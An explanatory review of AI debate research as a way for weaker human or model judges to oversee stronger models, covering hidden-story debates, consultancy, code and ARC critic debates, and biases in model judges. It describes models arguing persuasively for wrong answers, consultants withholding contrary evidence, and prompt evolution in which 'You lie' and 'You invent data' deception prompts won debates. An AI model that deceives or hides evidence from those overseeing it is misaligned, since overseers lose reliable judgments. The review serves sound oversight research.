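*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes a simpler kind of debate run with models based on Claude 2. Each debater writes one opening statement without seeing the other's, because earlier models had struggled to respond to their opponents over several rounds. A single model plays both debaters. Reinforcement learning rewards it for the winning statement and penalises it for the losing one. The size of the reward and penalty depends on how strongly the judge model prefers the winner.

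Radhakrishnan also trained the judge to predict the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second model, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%. So the debates helped, but the second model still scored well above chance, perhaps because the wording of the options revealed some answers. The judge's improvement also depended on having an answer key for training.

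The debater's Elo rating rose with training. But when Radhakrishnan plotted judge accuracy against the ratings of evenly matched debaters, he found no strong relationship. He thought this was probably due to the limits of the models at the time. Such a relationship did appear in a larger experiment a few months later.

### Making debaters more persuasive without an answer key

Khan and colleagues wanted debaters of many different strengths. They started with four language models and strengthened them mainly by the selection among sampled arguments described earlier, called best-of-$N$ sampling. A preference model, which hasn't seen the story, reads each of the $N$ versions of the debater's next argument alongside a stock reply in which the opponent merely insists on being right. The version that makes the preference model most confident in the debater's answer goes into the debate:

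$$a^*=\arg\max_{i\le N}\;\log p(\text{debater's answer}\mid a_i,\ \text{stock reply})$$

The researchers also had a model criticise an argument so that the debater could revise it, but this helped less than best-of-$N$. Both methods work the same way whether the debater's answer is correct or not.

Next, 20 debaters played a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Each debater had four matches against opponents of similar strength, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings from the win rates. On a scale where plain Claude 2.1 is zero, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling averaged 141 points across three model judges, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 69% against plain Claude 2.1.

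The researchers then used the correct answers for the first time, to measure judge accuracy on 400 different questions. Accuracy rose with the debater's rating. This happened because nearly all debaters in the tournament were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, and the difference was largest for the strongest debaters. Accuracy also rose with rating when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were the judges, although these weaker judges were less accurate throughout.

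With the strongest debaters, model judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% for a model that saw only the question and the two answers. By the formula in the first section, 76% corresponds to a lead of about 200 Elo points for the correct side. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between answering without the story and answering with it.

Khan and colleagues trained 30 human judges and kept 21, choosing them by how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts, without using the answer key. Across 47 questions, these judges were right in 88% of debates. People who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time, but they answered a separate set of 24 questions. Human judges were more cautious than model judges, which tended to be overconfident. The human judges gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and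 94% of those were correct.

There is much less evidence that human judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. They saw debates in which each of two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60 by the model judges, argued against a copy of itself. The human judges were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, as expected, but about equally accurate with both weaker debaters, despite the 139-point gap between them. People and models may not find the same arguments persuasive, in which case ratings from model judges would be a worse guide to how a debater will affect people.

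Choosing the best of 16 arguments is also limited to arguments the model would have written anyway. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debater itself and found a similar upward trend.

### Why better consultants make judges worse

In consultancy, the same sampling method made judges less accurate, because consultants arguing for incorrect answers improved more than those arguing for correct ones. With the best consultants, model judges were right 54% of the time and human judges 78%.

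Khan and colleagues suggest that this comes partly from how developers train chat models. Such models already argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, so selection has more room to improve the incorrect arguments. But hiding the story from the judge would produce a similar effect even with a model without such training. Suppose a story has seven passages that support the correct answer and three that seem to support the incorrect one. A weak debater finds 30% of the passages on its side, and a strong one finds 90%.

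| Passages found | Weak arguer | Strong arguer |
|---|---|---|
| For the correct answer | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| For the incorrect answer | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Lead of the correct side | 1.2 | 3.6 |

A judge in a debate can compare the two sides, so a judge who makes random mistakes in weighing the passages will reach fewer wrong verdicts when the lead is 3.6 than when it is 1.2. A judge in a consultancy sees only one row of the table and has to decide whether that is enough. Suppose this judge accepts any answer backed by about two good quotations. The judge then accepts only the correct answer when the arguers are weak, but accepts both answers when they are strong, and accuracy drops to 50%.

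The judge could demand more quotations, but would need to know how many the story contains to tell whether any were missing. Human judges' mistakes fit this account. Khan and colleagues examined every wrong verdict and found that in 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of their failed consultancies to the same problem. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but if none appeared, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it didn't exist.

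### Do judges recognise better reasoning, or just receive better evidence?

The debaters quote parts of a text that the judge can't otherwise read, and the text supports the correct answer. A judge might therefore become more accurate just by reading the quotations, with no particular ability to tell good reasoning from bad. This is a simpler explanation than that judges pick the right answer because they recognise the better argument.

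Khan and colleagues tested this most directly by varying what GPT-4-Turbo debaters could show a GPT-4-Turbo judge: only arguments, only quotations, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate because the debater with the incorrect answer could then explain away the quotations. The researchers kept both in their main experiments because that is more natural for human readers.

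This agrees with a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues, in which excerpts helped people and arguments added nothing. Human judges in the later study also seem to have relied on the quotations. Of the 16 who filled in a feedback form, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide. In 67% of the debates the judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly, and often the story contained a passage that would have settled the question.

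The effect of extra rounds on model judges also suggests that rebuttals weren't the main benefit. Debaters who write simultaneously can't answer each other until the second round, so if rebuttals mattered most, accuracy should have risen after the first. Instead, GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate after one or two rounds and stayed about level up to six, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse after the second. When Khan and colleagues tried debates without a hidden text, judges mostly did no better than they would have alone.

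But the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges saw an average of only 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in the consultancies, and were still more accurate. This seems to be because someone with the opposite aim chose half of the quotations. Michael and colleagues also suggest that when a well-informed opponent doesn't refute a claim, the judge has some reason to believe it even without a quotation. That would be an effect of argument itself, but their experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of better-chosen evidence.

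Finding the decisive sentence in a long story is also a skill, and probably a large part of what the Elo ratings measured. Among debaters built on the same model, the stronger ones used more and longer verified quotations. "More persuasive" in these experiments may therefore mean something close to "better at finding evidence". If so, accuracy rose with persuasiveness because better searching finds more evidence for the answer that the text supports. The same could happen in other fields where debaters can cite sources that a judge can verify, such as a dispute over what a set of medical records contains. These experiments give much less reason to trust the winner of a dispute in which both sides agree on the facts but disagree about what follows from them.

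### An objection and a small replication

Soon after the study came out, critics objected that its abstract overstated the results. The abstract said that debate consistently helps people and models answer questions, but the experiments had shown this only for one dataset and only when the debaters knew more than otherwise similar judges. Another complaint was that the title states a general rule in the present tense, which might mislead people in AI governance who read no further. The team replied that it had tried to keep the abstract short, agreed that the task was narrow, and said it would add caveats. Defenders of the title answered that titles have little room for qualifications.

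The published abstract of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* names the reading task and states that the judges lack information the debaters have, but the title hasn't changed. The critics were right about the scope, and the evidence about quotations strengthens their point, since debate may have worked mainly because the text was hidden from the judges.

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming repeated part of the experiment for about $60, using the original team's code without best-of-$N$ selection. GPT-4 Turbo played every role on 40 questions.

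| Condition | Correct verdicts out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the question and answers | 16 | 40% |
| Consultant defends the incorrect answer | 13 | 32.5% |
| Consultant defends the correct answer | 39 | 97.5% |
| Debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 | 75% |
| Judge reads the story | 34 | 85% |

Fleming gives the average accuracy for consultancy as 57.5%, but the two consultancy rows add up to 52 correct verdicts out of 80, or 65%. Debate's accuracy was higher than either figure, at 82.5%. In consultancy, the judge's approval was also weak evidence that an answer was correct. The judge accepted 97.5% of the correct answers and 67.5% of the incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, whereas the accuracy in debate gives a ratio of about 4.7.

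With 40 questions, the standard error on the debate result is about six percentage points. That is precise enough to confirm that debate helps on this task compared with no arguments, but not to show whether it comes that close to reading the story. The replication also doesn't test whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, because none of its debaters was optimised.

### Selecting prompts for persuasion or for truth

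*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, October 2025) did vary persuasiveness, and compared selecting for it with selecting for correct verdicts. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and evolved the instructions that told it how to argue. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the prompts competed in hidden-evidence debates on QuALITY questions. The weaker half of each family dropped out, and a language model wrote new prompts based on the survivors. The process ran for 20 generations, with versions of Qwen 2.5 that had 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

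In one set of runs, a prompt survived by winning debates, whatever the correct answer was. In the other, the researchers rated pairs of prompts by how often the debate between them led the judge to the correct answer, which does require an answer key. They then compared the judge's accuracy on the training questions with its accuracy on new ones. The difference is the generalisation gap:

$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy on training questions}-\text{accuracy on new questions}$$

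Selecting for persuasion gave a smaller gap than selecting for truth in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and number of training questions. The largest difference between the two methods, 13.94 percentage points, came from the smallest model with three training questions. Selecting for truth gave a gap of 11.67 points, and selecting for persuasion gave −2.27, meaning that the judge did slightly better on the new questions than on the training questions. With 100 training questions, the two methods differed by at most about three points, and selecting for truth gave the smaller gap for the 32-billion-parameter model.

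Reedi and colleagues take this as evidence that competition produces reasoning that transfers better to new questions. A more ordinary explanation is that selecting for truth picks the prompts that scored best on the training questions, and with only three questions, many of those prompts were just lucky. Their accuracy will tend to fall on new questions. Selecting for persuasion never uses the correct answers, so it doesn't systematically favour prompts that were lucky in this way, and the gap should be near zero. A small gap also doesn't mean that the judge is accurate, since a judge who is right 55% of the time on both sets has no gap.

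The researchers report that, on new questions, prompts selected for persuasion often matched or beat those selected for truth in judge accuracy, and that a prompt's Elo rating correlated strongly with judge accuracy ($r=0.892$). The correlation supports the earlier result that accuracy rises with persuasiveness, but it comes from one condition, the smallest model with ten questions. That condition also includes a control family of deliberately inept prompts, in which the researchers kept the worst performers. Prompts with low ratings and low accuracy can produce a high correlation even if the competent prompts hardly differ.

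In a run with the smallest model and 100 questions, the rationality prompts improved fastest at first, but the deception prompts, which had started from instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data", overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't select for persuasion alone, because doing so can reward deception. Their published debate prompts don't mention any check on quotations. If a debater invented a detail, the opponent could deny it, but the judge would have to decide which of them to believe.

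## Debates in which the judge can examine the question too

When a judge can read the whole problem and the proposed answer, an argument helps only if it leads them to notice or check something they would otherwise have missed. This is a harder test than the debates about hidden stories, where much of the help came from quoting text the judge couldn't see. It also resembles many of the tasks that developers want to supervise, such as reviewing a long program, where someone can see every line and still not know whether it works.

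### Mixed results in 2024

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with other procedures on nine sets of questions, using 128 questions from each. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, the judge could see everything the debaters could. These six included mathematics, logic puzzles, very difficult science questions and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and four models of different strengths acted as judges. The strongest judge was also Gemini 1.5 Pro.

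Debate made judges more accurate than assigned consultancy on every question set. A more useful comparison is with a judge who answers alone, since a debate that does no better isn't worth running. Debate beat answering alone when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge. Without a hidden article, the results were mixed, and even judges moderately weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing. Carro and colleagues note that in the same experiments debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

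Kenton and colleagues also tested open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it. Compared with open consultancy, the judge did slightly worse when the first debater's answer was correct and much better when it was incorrect. Whether adding an opponent improves the judge's overall accuracy depends on how often the first debater is right. Suppose the first debater is right on 84% of questions, and the opponent lowers the judge's accuracy by 5 percentage points on those questions and raises it by 20 points on the rest. Overall accuracy then falls by one point, even though the judge accepts fewer incorrect answers.

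Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found with stories the judges couldn't read. One possible reason for the weak results is that judging a debate was unfamiliar to the models, since developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues returned to the problem in May 2026 with much stronger models and proposer-critic debate. The critic first says whether it agrees with the proposer's solution, then both models write two speeches, and the judge rules on the solution. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. Neither procedure therefore makes a model defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen.

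The problems came from two sets. One contains 976 competitive programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes tests that the models can't see. The other, ARC-AGI-2, contains 120 puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1, consultancy to debate (95% interval) |
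|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | 63% | 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | ARC | 61% | 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, but the first of those gains depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace an example through the code. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved by 8 points of macro-F1 and debate hardly changed, which cut debate's advantage over consultancy to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as the more reliable estimate for that pairing.

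In these three pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was 14.0 to 18.5 points higher when it saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement than when it saw the solution alone, so these gains are not only due to consultancy misleading judges. Debate had rarely beaten a judge without debaters in 2024. Extra computing power doesn't seem to explain the result on the programming problems either, since adding a second independent consultant did not significantly improve the Qwen3.5-35B judge and made the Qwen3-4B judge worse.

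### Fewer incorrect answers accepted

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from judges accepting fewer incorrect solutions. In the three pairings where debate helped, these acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. This understates the change because most solutions were correct. The false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted, fell by more than 20 points in each pairing. The following estimates use the error counts that Elasky and colleagues published and are approximate because the procedures didn't all cover exactly the same problems.

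| Debaters and judge | False acceptance rate, consultancy → debate | Likelihood ratio, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 61% → 33% | 1.6 → 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 49% → 22% | 2.0 → 4.5 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 70% → 47% | 1.4 → 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 42% → 42% | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 38% → 43% | 2.2 → 2.1 |

Even after a debate, the Opus judge accepted almost half of the incorrect solutions. Its approval was about as informative as that of the two judges that debate didn't help, although the tasks were different.

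The Opus results also show what explanation and criticism each contribute. When Opus 4.5 saw only a solution, it rejected about 35% of the correct ones and accepted about 40% of the incorrect ones. When it also saw a consultant's explanation, it rejected almost no correct solutions but accepted 70% of the incorrect ones. The explanation apparently helped the judge recognise correct rules, but it also made incorrect rules look plausible. Adding a critic reduced the share of incorrect solutions accepted to 47%, and the judge still rejected almost no correct ones. With both an explanation and a critic, the judge therefore accepted more correct solutions than when it saw the solution alone, but it was slightly worse at rejecting incorrect ones.

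### What a useful criticism looks like

One of the programming problems asks for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The proposer's program treated $s$ as too small only if it was less than $n$. However, the smallest possible total is $2n-1$, which occurs when the root is the parent of every other node. The root's subtree then contains all $n$ nodes, and each of the other $n-1$ subtrees contains one.

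Without a critic, the judge went through the examples in the problem statement, ticked off a list of checks and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried a test case that neither debater had supplied. It worked out that three nodes give a total of at least $3+1+1=5$, saw that the program would wrongly attempt a total of 3, and rejected the program.

In an ARC debate, the Opus critic pointed out that the proposer had filled the output with copies of the input grid, whereas each worked example contained only one copy. The critic then dropped this valid objection, but the judge checked it against all five examples and correctly rejected the solution.

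The gpt-oss judge missed a similar opportunity. The proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct output was 1. The critic named this input in its last speech but misstated what the program would print. The judge replied, incorrectly, that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

### When the critic has something to add

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold:

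- The critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The comparison is with a judge who sees only the solution.
- The judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

The first condition concerns the ability to check solutions, not produce them. The debater was better at checking than producing in every pairing, so that gap can't explain why debate helped in only some pairings. The critic's lead over the judge in checking explains the results better. The published counts imply a lead of about 19 points of macro-F1 for the larger Qwen pairing, 16 for Gemini and 12 for Opus. For the smaller Qwen pairing it was about one point, and the gpt-oss critic was about six points worse than its judge.

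The researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 67% in consultancy to 53% in debate. Apparently, a second opinion led these two judges to do less work themselves. No person checked the labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be explained by sampling error.

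The evidence for the first condition is stronger than for the second. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a judge that checks carefully would gain from a critic no better than itself. It might, if the two tended to make different mistakes. A judge that defers to a much better critic without checking anything would also become more accurate. In the successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, which deference would also produce. The main evidence that the judges did more than defer comes from the transcripts.

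The critics in these experiments had no particular reason to deceive, since they could agree or disagree and their instructions rewarded them for being right. The results show that a weaker model can benefit from a better-informed second opinion, but not that it could resist a critic trying to mislead it.

Checking can also go wrong. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly described a working program, but the judge overruled them because of a bug it had invented, which the program already guarded against. Critics also objected to correct solutions in 3% to 11% of the programming debates, compared with less than 2% of the ARC debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does can easily seem plausible to a judge that isn't running it, whereas anyone can check a false rule for a puzzle against the worked examples.

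### Rebuttals added almost nothing

In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the critic's opening statement. For the programming problems, judging with only Qwen's opening statements cost about \$21 in total, compared with \$58 for full debates, and the extra speeches didn't improve the result.

For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, the extra speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, without making the verdicts more accurate. This fits the finding from the hidden-story experiments that extra rounds did little for model judges. It fits less well with Irving and colleagues' original picture, in which a dispute narrows over many turns to a claim that the judge can check. These disputes may have been too simple to need narrowing, since a single counterexample is enough to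 show that a program is wrong. Speeches that don't affect verdicts might still be useful in training, which this experiment didn't test.

### How far the results go

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They found the pattern after running the experiments, and the successful pairings were also the most capable ones. Both ARC pairings succeeded, but only one of the three programming pairings did. No pair of models attempted both tasks, so the difference could come from the task, the models' general ability or the critic's lead.

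One follow-up experiment does support the importance of the debaters' lead over the judge. The researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, and had it judge the same transcripts. Macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, which was most of the gain the critic had given the weaker judge, while in debate it rose only from 83.3 to 83.7. The benefit of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler prompt.

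Faulty answer keys can also distort such measurements. In an earlier experiment on a benchmark called BigCodeBench, debate seemed to raise the false acceptance rate from 30%, when the judge saw only the solution, to 90%. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to faulty problems and tests. One problem asked for a series covering a range of days, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten entries, as the problem specified, but the test required nine, so the judge was marked wrong for accepting a reasonable solution. A model-based review later flagged 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 problems as having at least one defect.

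### People judging unfamiliar technology

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested human and model judges on factual claims. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects, such as quantum computers and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each. In each pair, one statement was true and the other was false but fitted a broader misconception about the subject. The debater defending the false statement had to argue consistently from that misconception.

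In one debate, for example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false alternative was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. One debater described Concorde and the ban. The other argued that supersonic passenger aircraft had never worked reliably, so there had been nothing to ban.

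Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Participants recruited online first chose between two general statements about the subject. Most of them then answered the specific question before and after reading one debate. In consultancy, participants instead questioned one copy of the model, which defended either the true or the false statement. A third group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject.

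| Procedure | People | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, different question on the subject | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

Only the first group improved significantly (p = 0.028). Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate, which is arguably worse than having no effect.

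Part of the rise of 16 percentage points may be due to chance. The researchers deliberately balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with the misconception, which kept initial accuracy low. But the other two groups had the same design and started at around 51%, so the first group's start of 41.3% was probably partly bad luck. A group that starts unusually low tends to improve when it answers again. The first group's final score was also not far above guessing, at 53 correct answers out of 92, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 67%.

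The way people changed their minds is better evidence that debate helped. Of the 54 people who were wrong at first, 19 (35%) switched to the correct answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right (11%) switched away from it. If people had been guessing again, the two rates would have been about the same, as they were in consultancy (41% and 44%).

Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A gain of about 10 points is therefore a more realistic estimate than 16.

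Confidence after a debate was somewhat informative about whether an answer was correct. Carro and colleagues combined the first group with one of these further groups and found that 74% of answers given with at least 75% confidence were correct.

### Model judges on the same claims

When models judged the same debates, the results were quite different. Most of the models could already answer many of the questions correctly without being told what to believe.

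| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and only Gemma became significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and was not noticeably higher in debate.

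Much of the small models' error came from favouring whichever argument they read first. After a debate, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. The researchers showed every debate in both orders, so this bias lowers the models' average accuracy. A judge with this bias can't get much information from the arguments, however good they are.

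The larger models answered so many questions correctly that there were few mistakes for a debate to fix. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed the models to hold either the true general belief about a subject or the misconception.

| Judge | Told the true belief: correct before → after | Told the misconception: correct before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
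| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate pushed Claude and GPT-5.2 further towards what they had been told to believe, although the change for Claude could have been due to chance. People in the main debate group who held a misconception instead moved away from it, and their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%.

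A model told to hold a belief isn't much like a person who holds it, so these results don't show that models are more stubborn than people. GPT-5.2 gave the correct answer 85% of the time when it had no assigned belief. When asked to play someone who is mistaken, it may have used the debate to play that role more convincingly. Under the instructions, the judge also had to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, yet revise that perspective if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues accept that some of the results may reflect how each model resolved this conflict.

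### Judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had already tested human and model judges on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, grouping the judges by whether they held mainstream or sceptical views. People are more likely to have firm opinions about a pandemic they lived through than about quantum computers, so this is a better test of whether debate can overcome such opinions.

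Carro and colleagues report that human judges improved less in Rahman and colleagues' study than in their own. This might be because firm opinions are harder to change. But Rahman and colleagues' participants also started with higher accuracy, which left them less room to improve, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The two studies also got different results from model judges. In Rahman and colleagues' study, models given human-like personas were more accurate than both people and models without personas. In the later study, models instructed to hold certain beliefs ended up only about as accurate as people. Carro and colleagues think this may depend on how strongly an instructed belief overrides what a model already knows. If so, the accuracy of such judges depends largely on how the experimenter writes the prompt, which makes them a poor guide to how real sceptics would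 respond.

### Where debate helped and where it didn't

The human participants could see everything that the experimenter gave the debaters, but they didn't know what the debaters knew. Someone who has never heard of Concorde learns something from a debate that mentions it. In this respect the participants were more like a judge who can't read the story than like a model that learned about Concorde in training. To explain why people gained and most models didn't, Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold.

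In the programming and ARC debates, a critic can also give the judge new information by pointing out a flaw. For example, it may find an input on which a program fails, which the judge hadn't noticed even though it could see the whole program. Unlike in the story debates, the judge can then confirm the flaw without relying on verified quotations. The human participants couldn't check claims about Concorde this way, which may be one reason their final accuracy was so modest.

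General measures of ability don't predict the results nearly as well. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, and there were signs of this in the 2024 results. If so, Claude Sonnet 4 might have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit, and the small open models too weak to follow them. However, GPT-5.2 gained despite starting at almost the same accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4, and people gained even though they were probably the furthest behind.

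The critic's lead on the task itself is a more promising measure, and Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test for it on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate. This is practical for code, but a research plan or long-range forecast may have no labels to test with. The developer would then have to assume that a critic that does better on checkable problems also does better on problems nobody can check.

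## What convinces judges apart from correctness

In the debates about unfamiliar technology, the Gemma judge favoured whichever argument it read first, correct or not. Experimenters can measure a bias like this by changing one feature while keeping the answers the same, then counting how many verdicts change. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced CALM, a benchmark of twelve such biases in language-model judges. Its tests include swapping the order of two answers, padding one with extra words, and adding an invented citation.

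Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran nine of these tests, plus some of their own, on seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model is cheap to run because it returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. The median 2026 language-model judge in the study cost 37 times as much to run.

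Some judges change their verdict even when they see exactly the same prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues subtract these chance changes to get what they call the excess:

$$\text{excess}=\text{share of verdicts changed with the cue}-\text{share changed by repetition}$$

If a judge changes 26 of 100 verdicts when the cue is present and 10 of 100 when the same prompt is repeated, the excess is 16 per 100. The excess counts as a bias only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above 5 per 100. The table gives the excess for the main tests.

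| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37, 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16, 2 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7, 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13, 12 | 9–32 | 8–18 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7, 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15, 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
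| Emotional tone, on either answer | 17, 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |

In the padding and tone tests, both answers reach the correct result, and the better one explains it more clearly. In the other tests, the better answer is the one labeled as preferred in a public dataset. The figures therefore measure how easily a cue changes a verdict, not how often a judge accepts something false.

### Agreement with the judge's beliefs

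A judge may find an argument convincing because it already agrees with the conclusion. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments for opposing positions were, from 1 to 7. The simplest pairs differ by one word. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Neither sentence offers any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1.

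The gap appeared in every model. For harmful claims, the average difference between a claim and its negation ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B, out of a possible 6, and the largest average in any condition was about 3.4. Zahraei and colleagues also found that a bare assertion could score higher than a well-made argument against it if the assertion matched what the model had learned in training. Most of the models they list are small or old, so it is uncertain how large the gap is in the strongest current judges.

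None of four versions of the judge's instructions, including one that asked it to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed, removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation. An explicit instruction to be independent made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions.

Zahraei and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning in cases where a bare assertion scored at least 5. In 88% of these cases, the model gave a high score even though its reasoning mentioned that there was no evidence. In another 11%, the reasoning appealed to an unspecified scientific consensus, and in 1% it cited particular sources that the assertion didn't contain.

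This bias can make a judge more accurate, because a judge that sides with its beliefs will be right as often as its beliefs are. For example, a judge that believes bleach doesn't cure COVID-19 will side with the correct debater. When Zahraei and colleagues gave two debaters speeches with the same structure, the judges scored the debater on the true side higher, by 0.36 to 2.22 points for harmful claims after controlling for order. The arguments can't have caused that difference. Suppose a judge's beliefs are correct on 90% of questions and it always follows them. It will be 90% accurate, but the correct debater will lose whenever the judge starts out wrong, which is when a debate would be useful.

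The same ambiguity affects a test in which judges received an authoritative document that supported misinformation. Gemma-2-9B overrode the document in 90% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 39%. Overriding the document is the right response if it is wrong, but the same tendency would make a judge dismiss a document that corrects the judge's own error.

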